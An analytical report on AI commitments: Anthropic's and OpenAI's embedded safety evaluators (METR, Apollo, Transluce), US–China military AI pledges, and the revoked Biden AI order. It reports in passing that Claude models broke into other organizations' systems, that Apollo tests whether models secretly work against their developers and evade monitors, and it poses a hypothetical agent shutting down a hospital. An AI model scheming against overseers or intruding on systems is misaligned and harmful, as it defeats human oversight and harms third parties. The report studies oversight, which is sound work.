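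Accenture was an awkward choice because it did a lot of business with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies had also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A damaging report on Claude could hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps its clients use. Anthropic said it would pay for the evaluation directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

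On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an evaluator independent. They argued that evaluators shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Accenture fails the condition on commercial business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later set a looser standard, which rules out evaluators who hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet that standard, since such a large consulting company could probably do without Anthropic's fees.

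METR, which Anthropic announced as an evaluator on October 15, is more independent financially. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also relies on AI companies for access to their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them even though it says they don't pay it.

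According to CNA, the six METR employees embedded at Anthropic received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

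Anthropic is offering evaluators three tiers of access:

1. They investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
3. They have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

The label "embedded evaluator" covers organizations with different rights to publish. Only METR was known to be in the third tier, which lets it publish over Anthropic's objections. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in the first tier, where it can't publish without Anthropic's permission. It reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

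METR's team may be too small to use all the access it has. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that six people can't audit a whole company, but they could check a particular claim in a few days, such as whether a training run started in January.

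### Three dismissals and four agreements at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Zvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, gave a different account. He wrote that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

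OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint about confidentiality, and it may also have been trying to give evaluators less than Altman had promised. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could weaken any later agreement, because employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may say less to an evaluator, even when the company has approved the conversation.

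On November 16 OpenAI announced the first phase of its own program, with four evaluators:

- **Apollo Research** will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Its team of six will test four claims: that training did not reward such behavior, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
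- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. The two have also agreed provisionally on a review of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether finished models behave as intended. Both sides want a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
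- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training so that OpenAI's researchers can fix problems.

Goodfire's work looks the least like an independent assessment because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thinks it resembles contract work, and notes that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

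### The terms side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | METR's team started in October; investment in the work with Accenture is planned over five years | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks, with a second Transluce assessment intended |
| Scope | METR can report on risks, incidents and company practices; SecureBio reviews one chapter of a report | Each evaluator has a set subject, and METR's is a single training run |
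| Staff and internal messages | METR has roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, which presumably includes internal messages | Evaluators speak to approved staff and can ask for others; none can read Slack, the company's messaging system |
| Funding | METR takes no payment; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no payment; the terms for the other three are unclear |
| Control over publication | METR can publish without approval, and can challenge redactions in public | Apollo can publish with redactions but needs confirmation for what staff tell it; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

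METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allow the fairest comparison because the evaluator is the same. METR can report on incidents at Anthropic and on how the company behaves. At OpenAI, it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey of its models' misbehavior that METR had proposed.

Apollo's publication rules are better than a simple comparison with METR's might suggest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it has to prove it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal, though readers wouldn't learn what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

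### Does OpenAI's program break Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read Slack messages. Interviews and internal messages matter because an evaluator often doesn't know what to ask for until somebody mentions it.

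The most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement may be its rule about OpenAI employees who aren't approved to talk to the evaluators. If one of them contacts Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a safety test therefore couldn't explain the concern to Apollo without OpenAI first learning of the contact. Many would probably keep quiet because of October's dismissals.

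Mother Jones, an American magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property. Zvi's main complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although he calls the evaluators credible and their work valuable. The three dismissed researchers also see the program as a retreat from Altman's promise.

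OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected "to deepen these relationships over time". It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about what they learn informally.

OpenAI is right that standards are lacking. Charnock and colleagues had found in January that there was no common way to describe how much access an evaluator has. But Altman supplied a standard himself when he compared the evaluators to employees. An evaluator who can't read Slack and can speak only to approved staff plainly has less access than an ordinary employee. METR had also published proposals a month earlier, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions.

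The promise to deepen access is more plausible, since OpenAI called this a first phase and a company might sensibly start with a pilot. But OpenAI gave no date for employee-like access, so nobody can say when it would be late. On balance, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far, though it still could. Anthropic has kept its own promise with one evaluator, except for the three kinds of information it withholds.

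### What would this cost a firm with something to hide?

Any AI company that lets evaluators in, careful or careless, risks leaks of its trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared such leaks. A company that is hiding something also risks exposure, and that risk depends heavily on what the evaluators may examine.

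In the earlier example, trust is worth 50 to the company and exposure would lose it 200, so hiding a breach is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Suppose an evaluator who can look anywhere has a 40% chance of finding the breach and a 90% chance of being able to publish what it finds. The chance of exposure is then 36%, and the expected loss of 72 is more than the 50 that trust is worth, so the company would do better to keep its promise.

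If the evaluator may examine only a quarter of the company's safety work, and the breach is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of exposure falls to 9% and the expected loss to 18. With these numbers, the evaluator would need access to about 70% of the work before hiding a breach would no longer be worthwhile for the company. If the company chooses what the evaluator examines, it may be able to keep the breach out of the review, and the expected loss could be close to zero.

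By this reasoning, Anthropic's agreement with METR would be quite risky for a careless company, and OpenAI's four agreements much less so. OpenAI's four evaluators together examine more than any one of them does, and Apollo's question about what models have done during internal use could certainly produce an embarrassing answer. But a company that had skipped a promised test or ignored a warning from its staff could accept all four assessments with little fear that they would reveal it.

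OpenAI's narrow terms don't prove that it is hiding anything, since a careful company might also refuse broad access if it expected leaks to hurt it more than the added trust would help. Receivers can learn more by asking what each restriction protects. Anthropic's refusal to show METR its model architecture protects a valuable secret and hides little about the company's conduct. OpenAI's requirement that Apollo involve it before talking to an unapproved employee is harder to justify this way, because a confidentiality agreement could protect the same secrets without identifying the employee to OpenAI.

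### Did Anthropic's promise cause OpenAI's?

Altman almost certainly made his promise when he did because Amodei had just made his. He was replying to Amodei's proposal, on the same day, and offered nearly the same access. The companies' first safety frameworks came months apart, so they are weaker evidence of influence. The Hugging Face attack put both companies under pressure to act, but it doesn't explain why Altman chose this promise on that day.

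But OpenAI linked the agreements it signed two months later to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's September promise. By then OpenAI was also under much heavier legal pressure, and California sued it on the day of the announcement. OpenAI must have negotiated the agreements before the suit, though it may have known one was coming.

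OpenAI had also begun trying out embedded evaluators before Amodei's essay. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial from July 21 to August 11, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work with the company's internal code, documents and some technical staff. So OpenAI would probably have invited evaluators back even if Anthropic had made no promise.

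Amodei's essay seems to have led OpenAI to make a bigger promise than it otherwise would have, but not to give evaluators the access it promised. Anthropic published METR's terms on October 15, which gave OpenAI a month to copy them, but OpenAI chose narrower ones. The third test is whether a commitment changed what others did. So far, Anthropic's pledge has clearly affected what Altman said, but its effect on OpenAI's actions is doubtful.

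### Has any evaluator published an unwelcome finding?

Anthropic has let METR in, though not under the September promises. On November 5, METR published two reports on the company, based partly on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that most of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI.

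This was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. But it may also have been partly welcome, because the company was about to sell shares and investors might well be pleased to hear that its products were improving twice as fast.

METR also found that Anthropic's public Risk Report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further. From her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the company had already crossed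 its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

A company that could control METR's conclusions would probably have removed these ones. But Anthropic did redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but complained that the public had to rely on its judgment more than METR thought ideal.

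Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods behind the acceleration. Anthropic could also use it to justify withholding almost any evidence about how it builds its models, and outsiders can't judge whether the company used the argument fairly.

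McCandlish also wrote that this investigation was separate from the embedded evaluator program and began well before it. So the reports are evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic and that Anthropic will let it, but they are not yet evidence that the September promise has worked. OpenAI has also allowed unwelcome findings. METR and Redwood published weaknesses they found during their summer trial, though only in a broad summary.

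As of late November, neither company's new program seemed to have produced a public report. METR was still investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI will end around mid-March 2027.

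## Did commitments on military AI reassure other states?

No government has offered a rival access to its military AI comparable to that of METR's evaluators, who can read many of Anthropic's internal records. The United States has instead published rules for its own weapons, asked other states to endorse a set of principles, and agreed with China that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. There is little sign that any of this reassured China or Russia. The United States and China have agreed on some wording and on a channel for reporting AI accidents, but neither is known to have changed its forces or plans because of the other's promises.

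### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued its main rule on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

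The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep saying it does. *Should Algorithms Control Nuclear Weapons Launch Codes?* noted in 2023 that US military leaders had often promised a human in the loop anyway. A Chinese analyst who compares those promises with the directive will find that the officials promised more than it requires, and may trust both less.

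The 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons gave rivals little new reassurance. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023) calls it the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original, but Human Rights Watch (2023) says it did not radically change the policy. It also wasn't written mainly for rivals. The debate blog debatearguments reports that Horowitz, who helped write the update, attributes it partly to the war in Ukraine, which showed that AI-enabled weapons were useful and that armies needed them because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

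Foreign governments can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but not the reviews it requires. Congress can check more, because it requires the Pentagon to report each year through December 2029 which autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The Pentagon would face few consequences for breaking the rule, since the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need and the department can rewrite the directive without anyone else's approval.

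An aggressive state would want such reviews too, because malfunctioning weapons may kill its own troops. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. The clinic wants a binding treaty and so has reason to criticize the directive. But its point matters for signaling, because a rival may worry more about a rule that gives the United States reliable autonomous weapons than about having no rule at all.

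### The Political Declaration and the nuclear pledges

In February 2023 the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, 2023). It calls on states to develop military AI in line with international law, be open about the principles behind it, and test it to high standards. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

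Most of the endorsers already had little fear of American weapons. Their support may have spread good practice among allies, but it is poor evidence that the declaration reassured anyone. In the experiments on Iran's nuclear agreement, too, costly signals had the most effect on the people who needed reassurance least.

The first version of the declaration also said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 left this out. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar pledge in 2022, in a joint paper for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

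In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be much broader. AI already supports American nuclear forces by guarding facilities against cyberattacks, modeling conflicts and managing logistics, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, in which the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru summarizes a *South China Morning Post* report. A president could order a launch because of a false warning from software without breaking the pledge.

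| Commitment | Who can check it | What breaking it would cost | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | The Pentagon, and Congress through annual reports | Criticism in Congress | Weak tying hands, plus a small installment cost for the reviews |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Each state checks itself | Embarrassment among partners | Weak tying hands |
| American, British and French nuclear pledges, 2022 | Only the three governments themselves | Embarrassment among treaty members, if they found out | Weak tying hands |
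| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Neither government can inspect the other | Some of the other's trust, and perhaps future talks | Weak tying hands |

The nuclear pledges require almost no sacrifice, because few leaders, even aggressive ones, would want to let software start a nuclear war. Aggressive and non-aggressive governments can therefore both make the pledge and keep it. It may still be useful, since even such a pledge can help two governments coordinate when they want the same thing. But it is little evidence of how either would use AI where their interests conflict.

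A state that broke its commitment could face much worse than embarrassment if the breach led to an accident. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts would be less forgiving of an AI system's mistake than of a human's. They might retaliate to punish a rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. This gives states a reason to keep humans in control, but retaliation would come only after an accident, and only if the victim learned that a machine was responsible.

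### What Chinese and Russian officials did in response

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper whose first case study covers military AI and autonomy, treats government statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways for governments to tie their own hands. It also warns that officials can misread a signal if they lack the context to judge the technology. Even an ambiguous vote can show how much a government is willing to commit to in public.

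In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore university, all the nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained. They included the United States, Britain, France and China, which had all accepted human control over nuclear launches in principle. Pravda.Ru says that nuclear-armed states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. Their refusal to support the resolution is consistent with the pledges, which cover the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. It also shows that these governments didn't want further limits, even non-binding ones.

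Russia has shown even less interest in such texts. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. But the Harvard clinic lists the United States and China alongside Russia among the countries that have resisted negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons since diplomatic talks began in 2014.

China's reaction is better documented. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland for the first official talks with China on AI risk. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally views any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

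Sullivan's account is an American reading of Chinese motives, but the suspicion he describes is easy to understand. The United States was giving up chip sales to slow China's progress in AI while offering only words to reassure it. If Chinese officials judge signals by their cost, the export controls were a stronger signal than the reassurances.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that Chinese defense scholars see AI as a unique chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it, which is an obstacle to American reassurance. The paper examined 59 Chinese-language articles by military officers, defense engineers and academics. The articles date from 2020 to 2022, so they can't show how their authors reacted to the later pledges.

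Another study, cited by Patell and Guest, found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A directive that binds only the Pentagon covers just part of what these researchers are watching. CSET suggests that commitments on AI are more credible when officials and company leaders send compatible messages. Their messages conflicted in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic, partly because the company wouldn't allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons.

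Specialists from the US and China agree more readily. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes an unofficial dialogue whose work informs official talks. Its members warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Their joint warning shows that experts on both sides fear accidents, but not that either government believes the other's promises.

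### Words and weapons programs

China has at times supported some kind of international ban on autonomous weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* contrasts that support with the Chinese military's procurement, citing a CSET analysis of thousands of requests since 2022. The requests show the People's Liberation Army building prototypes of AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

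The United States is spending heavily too. The Pentagon has spent at least $75 billion on AI since 2016 and requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, according to debatearguments, which cites the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

None of this breaks a pledge, because neither government promised not to build such weapons. An army can also buy autonomous vehicles and still require an officer to approve each strike. But military planners prepare for what a rival could do, so these purchases still give them more to worry about.

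Better evidence of reassurance would be a canceled weapon, a slower program, or an internal assessment that a rival had become less threatening. Such assessments are secret, so commitments may have reassured other states without outsiders knowing. A state might also believe a rival's promise and arm anyway, because it can't be sure that the rival's next leader will keep it.

### Fewer signatures in 2026

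The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of the resulting documents is legally binding. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document at The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. Neither country endorsed the document from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

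Of the 85 countries attending the summit, 35 signed the declaration there, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The total had reached 40 by late February and 45 by July. The July list, in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), still didn't include the United States, China or Russia.

The document contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. It asks states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". An expert panel set up by the summits had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final text left out that recommendation.

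RSIS points to delays and worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe, including a dispute over Greenland. The American refusal may therefore have as much to do with diplomacy as with weapons. But because endorsing the document would have demanded so little of the United States, a rival should learn more from the refusal than from the two earlier endorsements. A new administration had declined to renew its predecessor's promises, which illustrates the problem in signaling that arises when the sender's type changes.

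American defense policy retains some restraint. The 2023 directive can remain in force for up to ten years. Patell and Guest also report that the defense authorization act for 2026 creates a Pentagon committee on future AI, whose tasks include proposing guardrails against misuse. These guardrails could signal restraint to rivals if the Pentagon published them, but so far the committee mainly shows that Congress wants the department to consider guardrails.

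### A channel for AI accidents

Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks with China, but says it didn't seem very interested. That changed after Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals about the model led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Fear of the technology seems to have done more to restart the talks than any earlier promise of restraint.

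After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson welcomes further exchanges but insists that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The spokesperson's reported remarks do not indicate whether Beijing trusts American intentions.

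The White House gave no start date for the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. The governments also hadn't said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russia's state-owned Sputnik, quotes a November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

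VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on how the channel might work. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to share those reports. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations allow.

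Washington set up a direct hotline with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, and CSET says the United States benefited from it. But CSET warns that more actors now influence how signals are sent and read, which leaves plenty of room for misperception. A hotline can carry an urgent message, but the receiver still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance it was an accident. If Washington calls to say it was an accident, Beijing's estimate should barely change, because an attacker would say the same.

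Beijing's estimate that the incident was an accident should rise if Washington also hands over the agent's logs. If, for example, the US government could produce convincing logs after 90% of genuine accidents but could fake them after only 25% of deliberate attacks, then of 100 such incidents, 54 would be accidents with convincing logs and ten would be attacks with faked ones. Beijing's estimate should then rise to about 84%. Logs could also reveal how an American model works, so deciding what to share matters as much as opening the line.

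After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This is much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would check compliance.

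The agreement's meaning is also unclear. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, points out that American weapons such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system can already select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. If the agreement requires a human to approve every shot, the United States doesn't comply now, but if switching the system on counts as human involvement, neither country may have to change anything.

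Pravda.Ru reported that officials from the United States, Russia and China discussed human control of nuclear weapons at a meeting in Shenzhen. None of the three governments seems to have announced an agreement.

### What might convince a rival

*Demonstrating Restraint*, a February 2026 paper by Patell and Guest, asks how the United States could show that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. It concludes that no policy available today would be enough to reassure a rival that is sure both that the United States will gain such a lead and that it wants to exploit it. A rival that doubts either point would be easier to reassure.

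The paper's central difficulty is that a penalty that looks large today may seem small to a country that AI has made far richer and more powerful. Putting reputation or money at stake would then be a somewhat weaker guarantee that the country will keep its commitments.

In the earlier example, a penalty of 120 made both types keep the promise without revealing which was which. Tying hands can also separate the types, but only under conditions that few real commitments come close to meeting. If war means a loss of 60 and domination is worth 100, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be above 160. The aggressive state would also have to fear losing its lead so much that not exploiting it seemed worse than war. It would then refuse to make the promise, while a restrained state without that fear would make it.

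Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weaker measures. The US government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, require consultation with Congress before a first strike, and tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Regular diplomacy would let the United States renew its assurances as leaders change and find out whether the other side believes them.

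They also suggest updating Directive 3000.09, but warn that a rival might take the update as a sign that the United States had discovered a new AI capability, and speed up its own work.

The stronger options are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The chips would serve as the escrow deposit described earlier, because the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival.

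Weapons could also have built-in limits. For example, a missile could disable itself when it enters a certain country's airspace. The paper calls such measures foreclosure guarantees because they would make an attack difficult or impossible, not just expensive. A rival would need proof that nobody could remove the limits and that the United States wasn't keeping enough ordinary weapons to attack anyway.

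### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Missile silos are large, take time to build and stay in one place, so states can find and count them with satellites. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how their guidance works. An AI system can run in an ordinary-looking data center, and satellite images don't show which model is running there or what it can do.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to verify two claims. The first is that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't help with an attack. This is hard to test even for a model's developer, since users regularly get models to do things the models are supposed to refuse. Foreign inspectors would face the same problem while the developer tried to hide its trade secrets from them.

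The second claim is that there are no dangerous systems the rival doesn't know about. Checking this could mean tracking a large share of US computing power to rule out secret data centers. Inspectors could prove a breach by finding one undeclared model, but if they found none, they might have looked in the wrong place.

The findings of even a good inspection can quickly go out of date. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A harmless model might also help design a dangerous successor or an ordinary weapon. Replacing dismantled missiles takes factories and time, which gives a rival more chance to notice.

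Tying some promises about AI to hardware could make them easier to check. For nuclear weapons, Pravda.Ru lists proposals for one-way data links, which would let software send warnings to a command center but not control the launch systems, and for mechanical locks that need two people to open them. An inspector could examine such equipment without reading any code. But a government would have to let a rival's inspectors near its nuclear command system, and no pledge so far includes that.

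## Did government commitments on civilian AI last?

Commitments on civilian AI should be easier to believe than those on military AI, which rivals can't inspect, because citizens, companies and allies can read the rules and see some of their effects. But on his first day back in office, Donald Trump canceled the main commitment that Joe Biden's administration had made between 2022 and 2024. His administration kept the government's AI testing office but changed its purpose. The European Union has kept its AI law, though in 2026 it postponed some of the law's most important duties.

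### Democratic AI as a signal

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* uses the term "democratic AI" for building commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy into the design, development and use of AI. A government can signal such commitments by, for instance, setting rules for its own agencies or signing a treaty.

The Biden administration faced the kind of hypocrisy charge that CSET had warned about. Six weeks after Biden issued a major order on AI, the Soufan Center's *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that critics saw the government's own use of facial recognition as a threat to civil rights.

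The danger CSET describes, a charge of hypocrisy, is a kind of audience cost, so it also gives the signal some of its value. A government that plans to ignore people's rights risks more by promising to respect them than a sincere government does. But a sincere government can suffer too, because one agency's misuse of a tool may embarrass all the others.

CSET also warns about partners that don't share these values. A country that uses facial recognition to watch its own citizens may take American talk of democratic AI as criticism. The United States may lose that country's cooperation if it presses the point, but it looks hypocritical if it keeps quiet.

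### What the Biden administration promised

In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems that could significantly affect the public's rights. Kolt (2024) classes it as "soft law", meaning guidance without legal force. It was close to cheap talk, because an administration that neglected it could expect little worse than criticism.

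Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was a stronger signal because federal agencies have to follow a president's orders. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) describes it as a response to growing public anxiety about AI after the release of ChatGPT. Biden told agencies to write new safety and security standards and required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. According to the Soufan Center, the order drew some opposition from supporters of open-source AI, who warned that it could make it harder for the public to find flaws in important models.

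Biden could direct agencies by executive order, but he mostly needed Congress to fund the work. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center noted that his order provided no money for a pilot program to give academics access to expensive computing power, and warned that a funding shortage could put the program at risk.

The administration also set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The United States then signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on September 5, 2024, as one of the first ten signatories, along with Britain, Israel, Norway and the EU. Eunews (2024) called the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

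### An order that lasted 15 months

Trump revoked Order 14110, Biden's AI order, on January 20, 2025. His order, published by the White House as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists it 59th among 78 canceled items. The opening section explains the cancellations by criticizing diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", and doesn't mention AI. Trump also told two of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the canceled orders.

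The reversal was foreseeable from the election campaign. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous executive order", which it said hindered innovation.

Order 14110 committed only Biden, because a successor could cancel it in a day. Biden's supporters could have punished him for dropping it, but Trump had never promised to keep it. Once the platform had promised repeal, Trump would have broken his word by keeping the order, so the audience cost worked against the commitment. Patell and Guest call such a change in the sender a type shift. The order was decent evidence of what Biden's administration wanted but poor evidence of what the United States would do over the next ten years.

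Suppose that in October 2023 an ally thought the opposition had a 50% chance of winning the next presidential election and, if it won, an 80% chance of canceling the order. The ally would then give the order a 60% chance of surviving that election and, at the same odds each time, a 22% chance of surviving three. Repealing a law normally requires both houses of Congress as well as the president. If this reduced the risk to 10% per election, a law with the same content would have a 73% chance of surviving all three.

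These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why allies could sensibly welcome the order without basing long-term plans on it. An ally could rely on the order when deciding whether to cooperate on tests the following spring, but not when deciding whether to build its own regulatory system around American standards.

### Which parts survived?

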